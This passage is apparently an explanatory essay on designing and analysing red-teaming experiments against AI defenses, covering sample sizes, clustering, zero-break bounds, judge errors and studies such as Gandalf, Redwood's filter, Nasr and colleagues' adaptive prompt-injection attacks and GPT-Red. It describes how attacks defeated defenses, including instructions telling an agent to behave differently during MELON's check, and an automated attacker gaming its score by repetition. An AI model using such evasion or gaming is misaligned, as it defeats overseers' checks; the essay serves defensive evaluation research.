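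| Type of model | How it works | Attacks, 2.7B | Attacks, 13B | Attacks, 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Sees one example conversation; no safety measure | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | Sees 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | Writes 16 answers and keeps the two that the preference model scores as least harmful | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
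| Human feedback | Trained to write answers that the preference model scores highly | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

Workers tried to get the model to say harmful things in conversations that usually lasted one to four turns. At each turn they saw two answers and continued from the more harmful one. Afterwards they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The preference model also scored every answer for harmlessness, and the team used the lowest score in each conversation.

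By both measures, the prompted models were about as easy to attack as the plain ones, but the rejection-sampling models were much harder to attack. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the rejection-sampling models resisted attacks by being evasive, so some of their advantage may come from strictness.

The best-known finding is that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. But this appears only in the harmlessness scores; the attackers' own ratings show no clear trend with size for any type. The team had trained the human-feedback models to maximize the preference model's score, so a high score is weaker evidence for them than for the plain models. The team also paired each model with a preference model of the same size. If the largest preference model did the scoring, only the largest human-feedback model was trained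 with the same preference model that scored it, which could produce a trend by itself.

The attackers' ratings are not a reliable standard either. For 1,000 of the attacks, three reviewers rated each conversation's success on the same scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure.

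#### Whether the assignment was random

Ganguli and colleagues write that they assigned workers to models at random without telling them which model they faced. But they cannot have drawn from all twelve models throughout, because they built the rejection-sampling and human-feedback models using a preference model trained on attacks against the 52B prompted model. A companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), confirms that only one model was available at first, and reports that the pool of workers changed during the project and that the workers' quality probably improved.

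Data collection lasted from November 2021 to June 2022. Random assignment could balance attackers only among models that were available at the same time. If later workers were better at attacking, the newer models faced stronger attackers and were safer than they appeared.

Blinding and pay also differed in at least part of the project. According to the companion paper, workers noticed the rejection-sampling models were slower, and the team raised their pay to compensate.

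#### What the 38,961 attacks amount to

If 324 workers had contributed equally, each would have made about 120 attacks. With an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 119 × 0.1 = 12.9, so the full set of attacks would be equivalent to about 3,000 independent ones.

About 50 workers made 80 percent of the attacks. Suppose those 50 made about 620 each and the other 274 made about 28 each. If an analyst gives every attack equal weight, the effective sample size for an overall average is about 760, because the result depends mostly on those 50 people. Giving less weight to each attack by a prolific worker raises it to about 2,600. Some workers also mass-produced attacks from a template for requesting insults that start with different letters, which probably made their results even more alike.

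These figures are for a single average over all models. For comparisons between models, Ganguli and colleagues checked whether differences between workers could explain the results. The main findings held after they controlled for each worker's estimated general effectiveness, how harmful the stated plan of attack was, and which website had supplied the worker. But the analysis did not include the date, so it could not correct for workers who improved over the seven months.

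### How many attackers a comparison needs

Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a given size. They combine this with a 5 percent significance level, so that a defense with no effect would appear to have one in 5 percent of experiments. When each person provides one yes-or-no result, Rutterford and colleagues give a formula for the number needed in each arm:

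n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two break rates, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the power. The formula gives 40 attackers per arm for rates of 60 and 30 percent, and 191 for rates of 10 and 3 percent. A common refinement, which calculates the significance threshold from the two arms' combined break rate, raises these to 42 and 194.

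The second comparison needs more than four times as many people, even though its defense prevents a larger share of breaks (70 percent instead of 50). The next table applies the refined formula to defenses that all halve the break rate.

| Break rates compared | Attackers per arm | Expected breaks, both arms together |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 42 | 38 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 | 60 |
| 6% and 3% | 749 | 67 |
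| 1% and 0.5% | 4,673 | 70 |

The number of breaks needed changes much less than the number of attackers. Strong defenses are the hardest to compare because researchers have to recruit so many people to see enough breaks. Kaur calculates that 4,670 independent test prompts are needed per model, almost the same figure as in the last row. An automated benchmark can supply that many prompts, but a study that pays for two-hour sessions can hardly recruit 9,000 people.

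Small studies can detect only very large effects. An experiment with about 30 people per arm, as in the Tularosa study of network decoys, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the break rate from 60 to about 25 percent.

Giving each attacker several tasks reduces the number of attackers needed, but only up to a point. The next table shows how many attackers each arm needs to distinguish a 10 percent task success rate from a 3 percent rate, if each person attacks only one arm.

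| Tasks per attacker | Attackers per arm, ρ = 0.1 | Attackers per arm, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 5 | 55 | 86 |
| 10 | 37 | 72 |
| 50 | 23 | 61 |

Raising the number of tasks from 10 to 50 gives each person five times as much work but saves only 14 attackers per arm with the lower correlation and 11 with the higher one. Even with unlimited tasks, each arm would need about 20 people with the lower correlation and 59 with the higher one. Having the same people attack both arms, as described earlier, can reduce these numbers further. Measuring the time to a break also gives more information per person, if the analysis handles censored times.

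Researchers rarely know the correlation in advance. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that pilots are usually too small to estimate it precisely. It is safer to calculate the sample size for several plausible correlations and recruit enough people for a high one.

### What zero breaks can show

If nobody breaks a defense, its true break rate may still be above zero. When each attacker has an independent chance p of success, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest break rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

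p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

Under the rule of three, if none of n attackers breaks a defense, the 95 percent upper bound on the probability that an attacker breaks it is about 3/n. Zero breaks among 100 attackers therefore gives an upper bound of about 3 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

Anthropic's prototype bounty had 183 active participants, none of whom found a universal jailbreak. If they worked independently and were a random sample of a larger group, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of that group who would find one is 1.6 percent. A group of 10,000 similar attackers could therefore include about 160 who would succeed.

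Dividing by the number of prompts instead of the number of attackers makes the upper bound far too low. If 100 attackers send 50 prompts each without success, using 5,000 as n gives an upper bound of 0.06 percent. That is justified only if each prompt has the same independent chance of success, whoever sends it.

Showing that one defense's break rate is low takes far fewer people than comparing two defenses. Kaur calculates that 299 independent trials without a failure would put the rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, whereas distinguishing 1 percent from 0.5 percent takes thousands of trials per arm. If neither arm has any breaks, the experiment can't show which defense is better. If only the defended arm has no breaks, the other arm needs at least six for a significant result. This is because, with arms of equal size and a defense that does nothing, each break is about equally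 likely to occur in either arm. The chance that all the breaks occur in the same arm is about 6 percent for five breaks and 3 percent for six.

Failing to break a model is also weak evidence that it is safe if the attackers would have failed against almost any model. Kaur illustrates this with a campaign that would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. Failure is then nine times as likely with the safe model. If the campaign would instead break the safe model 85 percent of the time, failure is only 1.5 times as likely with it. Kaur asks evaluators to test their attackers on a model known to be vulnerable. A controlled experiment with an undefended arm already includes this test. If most people break the undefended model, lack of skill cannot explain why nobody breaks the defended one.

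### Models with terms for attacker and task

When attackers work on several tasks, analysts often use a mixed model, which estimates the defense's effect while allowing for differences between people and between tasks. For yes-or-no results, it usually has this form:

log[p / (1 − p)] = baseline + defense + attacker + task

Here p is the chance that a particular person breaks the AI model on a particular task, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. The attacker term is high for skilled people, and the task term is high for easy tasks. The analyst treats both terms as random draws from larger populations, which makes it possible to estimate how well the defense would work against other attackers and on other tasks. The defense term is the same for everyone unless the analyst allows it to vary.

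Suppose the defense term is −1.5, which multiplies the odds of a break by 0.22. An expert's chance of a break then falls from 60 to 25 percent, and a novice's from 10 to 2.4 percent. The same defense term gives reductions of 35 and 8 percentage points, so a report should also average the predicted chances in each arm and give the difference in percentage points.

Leaving out the task term can be as misleading as leaving out the attacker term. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested AI agents instead of human attackers, with 360 results per condition. These came from only nine programming problems, with 40 results each, and the design effect of about 13 made them worth roughly 27 independent results. Similarly, an experiment with hundreds of attackers but only four forbidden questions gives little evidence about a fifth. Running one analysis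 by person and another by task doesn't solve this. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* explains that the two together still give too many false positives, and that both terms need to be in a single model.

Analysts also have to account for people who appear in more than one arm. *The Convention Gap* (2026) compared how often people failed at a cooperative game with two different AI partners. The failure rates were 14.4 and 34.4 percent, and most of the data came from people who had played with both partners. When the analysis accounted for this overlap, the difference was 17.5 times its standard error. Treating the two groups as separate people would have reduced that ratio to 6.3. The conclusion was clear either way, but ignoring the overlap could hide a smaller effect.

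Mixed models may not work in experiments on strong defenses. If an arm has no breaks, the best-fitting defense term is minus infinity, and the software may report a meaningless number or fail. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of whether AI helps beginners with biology, handled this by switching to a method that pulls extreme estimates toward zero. It also had an ordered list of simpler models to use if the main one failed.

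The usual formulas for uncertainty are unreliable in small studies. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal distribution with fewer than a few hundred data points. With few attackers, standard corrections for clustering also tend to give intervals that are too narrow, even if those attackers made thousands of attempts. A simple alternative is to calculate one success rate per attacker and compare the two arms' averages with an ordinary t-test.

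### Randomization tests

A randomization test relies on the random assignment instead of a formula for how the results vary. The analyst assumes that each attacker would have had the same results in either arm, then reshuffles the arm labels many times and calculates the difference between the arms each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the one in the actual experiment.

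Suppose all four attackers in the undefended arm succeed and all four in the defended arm fail. There are 70 ways to split eight people into two groups of four, and two of them put all the successes in the same group, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With Rosa, Tom, Wei and Ines, two per arm, there are only six splits. Even a perfect separation has a p-value of 2/6, so an experiment with those four people could never give a significant result.

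Each attacker's results stay together when the labels are shuffled, so the test doesn't require an estimate of the intraclass correlation. But the shuffling has to match how conditions were originally assigned. In Tularosa, people in the same session usually had the same condition, so the analyst should shuffle labels among sessions rather than among the 123 people. Gandalf's organizers changed the chances of getting each model partway through, so an analyst comparing models should shuffle labels separately among early and late players. In Anthropic's 2022 study, an analyst could shuffle labels only among models that were available at the same time.

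The p-value does not show how large the effect is, so a report also needs the estimated difference and a confidence interval. Rutterford and colleagues cite simulations in which a similar permutation test had almost the same power as a mixed model, so researchers can use the simpler permutation test without losing much power.

### Many arms and decisions made in advance

An experiment with twelve models, like Anthropic's, allows 66 pairwise comparisons. Even if the models were all equally safe, testing every pair at the 5 percent significance level would produce about three apparent differences on average.

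The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Feffer and colleagues used it in their study of red-teaming instructions. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Holm's method, while all three are under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg is better suited to searching for promising defenses, and Holm's method to supporting a claim that a particular product works.

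Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of attackers needed. With three comparisons and the Bonferroni correction, each arm needs about a third more people. For example, distinguishing rates of 60 and 30 percent takes 57 people per arm instead of 42. Researchers can avoid this increase by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

Preregistration means publishing decisions about a study before collecting the data. Kaur recommends it for the kinds of harm to test, the smallest difference worth detecting and the rule for a final decision. An experiment with human attackers also needs a sample size or stopping rule set in advance. If researchers test for significance at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, a defense with no effect will appear to help or harm about 14 percent of the time.

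*LLM Wardens* (2026) reports a preregistered test of a safeguard in which one AI model oversees conversations where another tries to manipulate people. The 120 participants were the targets of the manipulation, not the attackers, but the same analysis would suit a red-teaming study. The analysis used a mixed model with a term for each participant, and a one-sided test because the team had predicted that the safeguard would reduce manipulation. A one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer people, but it cannot show that a safeguard makes things worse.

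### When attack success rates can be compared

Even with a large sample and careful analysis, an experiment can measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates makes sense only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the measurements capture those quantities accurately (measurement validity). To define such a quantity, researchers need to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, and under what conditions they work.

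Their main example of incoherence is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two automated attacks on Llama 2. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89 percent, and GCG had 31 percent. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, while GCG got a single final answer. If a request has a 1 percent chance of working each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98 percent.

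To test how much repetition alone could achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 unmodified requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high. The model complied at least once with 83 percent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88 percent, although that study used a different judge. Extra attempts can also inflate success rates in human experiments. If each attacker has a 30 percent chance of breaking a model, the chance that at least one of three independent attackers will succeed is 66 percent.

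A measurement can be invalid because the requests used in it are not clearly harmful or against the rules. One supposedly harmful request in that collection asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear violation among ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity.

Judge errors that differ between arms can distort a comparison even if the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both models. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attackers break both models half of the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of the answers from each. On the first model, the judge detects 76 percent of real breaks (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 16 percent of failed attacks (its false alarm rate). On the second, these rates are 90 and 30 percent. As a result, the measured success rate is 46 percent for the first model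 and 60 percent for the second.

A controlled experiment largely takes care of conceptual coherence by treating both arms alike, but random assignment does nothing to make the judge accurate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends having people label a small sample of the answers, then using those labels to estimate and correct the judge's errors. A simple version for each arm is

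true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) = 50 percent for the first model and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 50 percent for the second.

The correction removes the bias but magnifies the random error. Dividing by 0.6, as in this example, means the experiment would need nearly three times as many attackers as one with a perfect judge, and more still to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. When breaks are rare, it may be cheaper to have people check every answer that could plausibly be a success.

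## How far the results carry beyond the experiment

Random assignment makes a comparison of defenses fair for the attackers, task and model in the experiment. But developers usually care about other attackers, who will have more at stake and will be attacking a newer model, and a defense may work less well against them.

### When the average improves but the best attackers still get in

Suppose nine in ten attackers are ordinary and one in ten is an expert. Ordinary attackers break the undefended model 60 percent of the time and the defended model 10 percent of the time. Experts break either model 90 percent of the time. The defense lowers the average break rate from 63 to 18 percent, although it does nothing against experts.

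If one break is enough to do the damage, the developer needs to know whether anyone in a group will succeed. When k randomly chosen people attack separately and the average break rate is p, the chance of at least one break is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Number of attackers (k) | Undefended model | Defended model | Defense effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 18% | 45 points |
| 3 | 95% | 45% | 50 points |
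| 10 | over 99.9% | 86% | 14 points |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.3 points |

Researchers can estimate this best-of-k outcome from an ordinary trial by calculating what share of all possible groups of k attackers include someone who succeeded. If 18 of 100 attackers break the defended model, 88 percent of all groups of ten include at least one of them. But k can't be larger than the number of attackers in the arm. A study with 40 people per arm can't show what the best of 1,000 would achieve, since that person may be better than anyone the researchers recruited.

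If the experiment measures time, researchers can report how long the fastest tenth of attackers needed. This works even when most people fail, as long as at least a tenth succeed before the deadline. But in an arm of 40 people, the figure depends on only four. Redwood's time per successful passage and Gandalf's failure rate are averages, so neither shows how well the defenses worked against the best attackers.

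Many security researchers consider averages irrelevant. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power and ask whether a defense can be broken at all, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defense isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. They concede that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers, and an average does measure that benefit. A developer worried about both kinds of attacker needs to know the average and whether the defense can be broken at all.

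### Redwood's researchers and its contractors

Ziegler and colleagues say the attacks depend heavily on who writes them, which they call a serious limitation of their method. Redwood's contractors mostly submitted ambiguous injuries, while a researcher using the same editing tool got a blatant one past the filter. The team attributes the difference partly to the researchers using different search strategies from the contractors.

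Skill may not be the whole explanation, because the two groups also had different goals. Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) explains in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the contractors were told to get the filter's score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious. That pushed them toward borderline cases, whereas the researchers were looking for blatant ones. To separate the effects of skill and goals, the team would have had to give both groups the same instructions.

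Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to beat the filter, but the effect may have been larger or smaller for blatant injuries. The only evidence on severity is slight. One researcher rated the severity of ten passages per filter, without knowing which filter each had beaten, and gave somewhat lower ratings to those that beat the later versions. This could mean that training removed the worst failures first, or that contractors facing a harder filter settled for vaguer injuries.

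Researchers can partly correct for a difference in skill between red-teamers and real attackers if they measure the red-teamers' skill before the attacks begin. In a hypothetical example, a defense lowers the break rate by 40 percentage points for novices and 10 for experts. A study with 10 percent experts would find an average effect of 37 points. For a company that expects 80 percent of its attackers to be experts, the same results imply an effect of only 16 points. This correction requires enough experts in the study to measure the effect on them, and it doesn't work if the company's real attackers are more skilled than anyone in the study.

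### New tasks and new models

Pfister and colleagues warn that password extraction is too narrow a task to support conclusions about AI applications in general. Gandalf's players found out at once whether they had won, but someone trying to get weapon-making instructions may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one, which would make it harder to improve the next attempt.

Players are also not penalized for failed attempts in the game, while a company can close the account of someone who keeps triggering its filters. Pfister and colleagues estimated the effect of such a rule in Gandalf. They took winning sessions whose final prompt had gotten past every defense and checked how often the earlier prompts would have set off an alarm. Ending a session after the third alarm from the combined defense would have stopped 75 percent of these attacks. But the players did not know about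 any such limit, and attackers who did might send fewer careless prompts or open a new account.

It is also hard to apply the results to a new model. The Gandalf trial left out GPT-4o because it was not available when the team designed the game, and because the team worried that a much stronger model would discourage players. The team later sent GPT-4o prompts that players had written for the older models. GPT-4o refused fewer of these prompts than the older models had, but many of its answers did not contain the password. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that this replay could not show what players would have tried next after seeing GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o could therefore be easier or harder to break than the replay suggests.

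Replaying prompts works better for legitimate requests. With the strong system prompt, GPT-4o refused none of the borderline requests, compared with 3.5 percent for GPT-4 and 11.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini. A defense's refusal rate on legitimate requests therefore also needs to be measured again when the model changes.

Attacks often fail on a model they were not written for. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) describes a month-long contest in which red-teamers made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. According to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, 15 to 50 percent of attacks also worked on other models, depending on the model. If a developer tested a new model only with attacks that had worked on an old one, the success rate could therefore fall by half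 or more, even if people could break the new model just as easily.

### How fixed attacks compared with adaptive ones

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. Three of the defenses worked through prompts (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) and three through training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign). Four were filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor). The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, relied on a test meant to be hidden from the attacker.

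The team adapted its attacks to each defense and broke most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time. One of its methods was an automated search that used one language model to rewrite failed attacks and another to score the results, with up to 800 queries per scenario. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, the team compared this search with the benchmark's own fixed attack template. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded.

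| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

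With Gemini, MELON looks perfect against the fixed attack, but the search succeeded in 89 percent of scenarios. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarize what it has read, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. When the attacking model was told how MELON worked, it wrote instructions telling the agent to behave differently when summarizing. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the attack's success rate from 76 to 95 percent. A list of attacks compiled before MELON existed would probably not include that trick. Developers may also have trained a defense on the public attacks they later use to test it.

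Fixed attacks can also hide a defense's benefit. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so it could not show whether a defense helped. In the search, Spotlighting appeared to lower the success rate on that model by 28 percentage points, compared with 1 point on Gemini, so a defense's result on one model is a poor guide to its result on another. But each figure comes from a single search per scenario, and the team expects that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini more often. PIGuard did best on Gemini partly because it was strict. With it, the agent completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent.

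#### The human contest

The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants attacked ten models and five defenses by writing text that an agent would come across during a task, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, and the seven highest scorers each received between $250 and $8,000.

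The contest resembled a controlled experiment in some ways. For every defense, the organizers ran the same task with and without it. They hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a defense might be present. But in 17 of the 30 comparisons, attempts succeeded more often with the defense than without it. PromptGuard, for example, appeared to raise the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.3 to 23.8 percent.

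A filter that only blocks suspicious text is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much. More likely, participants reused attacks that had worked on the undefended version, or successful players kept submitting shorter versions of the same attack. The organizers did not randomly assign participants to versions or equalize their effort, so the contest does not measure the defense's effect, even though it included an undefended version.

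Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. As a group, people therefore beat the search, but a typical participant might not have. The group also had many independent tries at each scenario, while the search had one.

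### Whether AI attackers now outperform people

More recent results favor AI attackers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. It practiced against many defending models, which were trained at the same time to resist it. In July 2026, the team reported that GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers in scenarios from the large contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people.

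That gap probably exaggerates the difference between GPT-Red and a group of people. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human figure of 13 percent when it wrote a single attack. This suggests the figure describes a typical human attempt, not the share of scenarios that at least one contestant broke. GPT-Red could also test and revise its attacks on the defending model before submitting one. In training it often saw how likely the defender was to produce each word, which people using a chat window normally can't see. Still, GPT-Red wrote attacks for goals and settings that differed from its training, and its result is strong evidence that AI attackers can now outperform typical contestants.

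Another comparison had a similar result, but people were involved in both the automated and the manual attempts. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 1,674 participants and 214,271 attempts, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5 percent of the time and manual ones 47.6 percent. If participants chose whether to automate, the more skilled ones may have done so more often, which would explain part of the gap.

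### Using AI attackers in place of people

AI attackers would solve several problems of experimental design. Researchers can reset an AI attacker between arms, so it carries nothing over. They can then observe the same attacker's results in both arms, which is impossible with someone like Rosa in the earlier example. The results still vary by chance from run to run, but researchers can average over thousands of runs, which makes it practical to compare two strong defenses that attackers rarely break. An AI attacker also doesn't get bored, and researchers can give it the same number of queries in each arm.

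However, a thousand runs of one AI attacker measure the defense's effect on that attacker very precisely but, unlike tests with a thousand people, provide little evidence about attackers who search differently. Pfister and colleagues found in 2025 that automated red-teaming struggled to produce diverse attacks. Redwood had the same problem in 2022 when it tried to train a language model to attack its filter. Wallace and colleagues made diversity an explicit goal, and GPT-Red did produce some unusual attacks. One was a fake search result that imitated the defending model's reasoning, which the model followed as if it were its own. An AI attacker and human red-teamers may therefore find different weaknesses in the same defense.

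NIST, the US standards agency, argues that human contests are a better way to measure how defenses hold up against real adversaries, who keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to each target. GPT-Red, an AI attacker, also adapts to its target, so this argument is stronger against fixed tests than against tests that use AI attackers.

Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. When Nasr and colleagues trained one to make a model print a particular phrase, it learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text. This scored highly because language models tend to continue repetitions, but it revealed little about the defense. People can cheat too, but an AI attacker that learns from the score will find such a flaw sooner and use it in every run.

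A developer may also train and test a defense with the same AI attacker, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. Low attack success rates in such tests might partly reflect a defense that has learned to recognize that attacker, as Redwood suspected its filter had learned to recognize the contractors' attacks. A fair test needs attackers that played no part in the training, whether they are people or other AI models. The Decoder reports that about 3.8 percent of stronger prompt injections still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI trained with GPT-Red. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

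An AI attacker can be better than human red-teamers at breaking models and still be a poor substitute for them. Suppose people break an undefended model 60 percent of the time and a defended one 20 percent of the time, while an AI attacker breaks them 99 and 95 percent of the time. The defense lowers the success rate by 40 percentage points for people and 4 for the AI. The 4-point effect is relevant to a company whose adversaries will have an equally capable AI, and the 40-point effect to a company worried about people typing into a chat window. Many real attackers will fall between these two cases because they use AI to help them, so an experiment could also give its human attackers an AI assistant.

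Researchers could test directly whether an AI attacker can stand in for human red-teamers by randomly assigning people to two arms, running the AI attacker on both, and comparing the defense's effect against people with its effect against the AI. They would need to repeat this for several kinds of defense, since results from an AI attacker might predict the human results for a filter but not for a system prompt. No such comparison appears to have been published as of December 2026.
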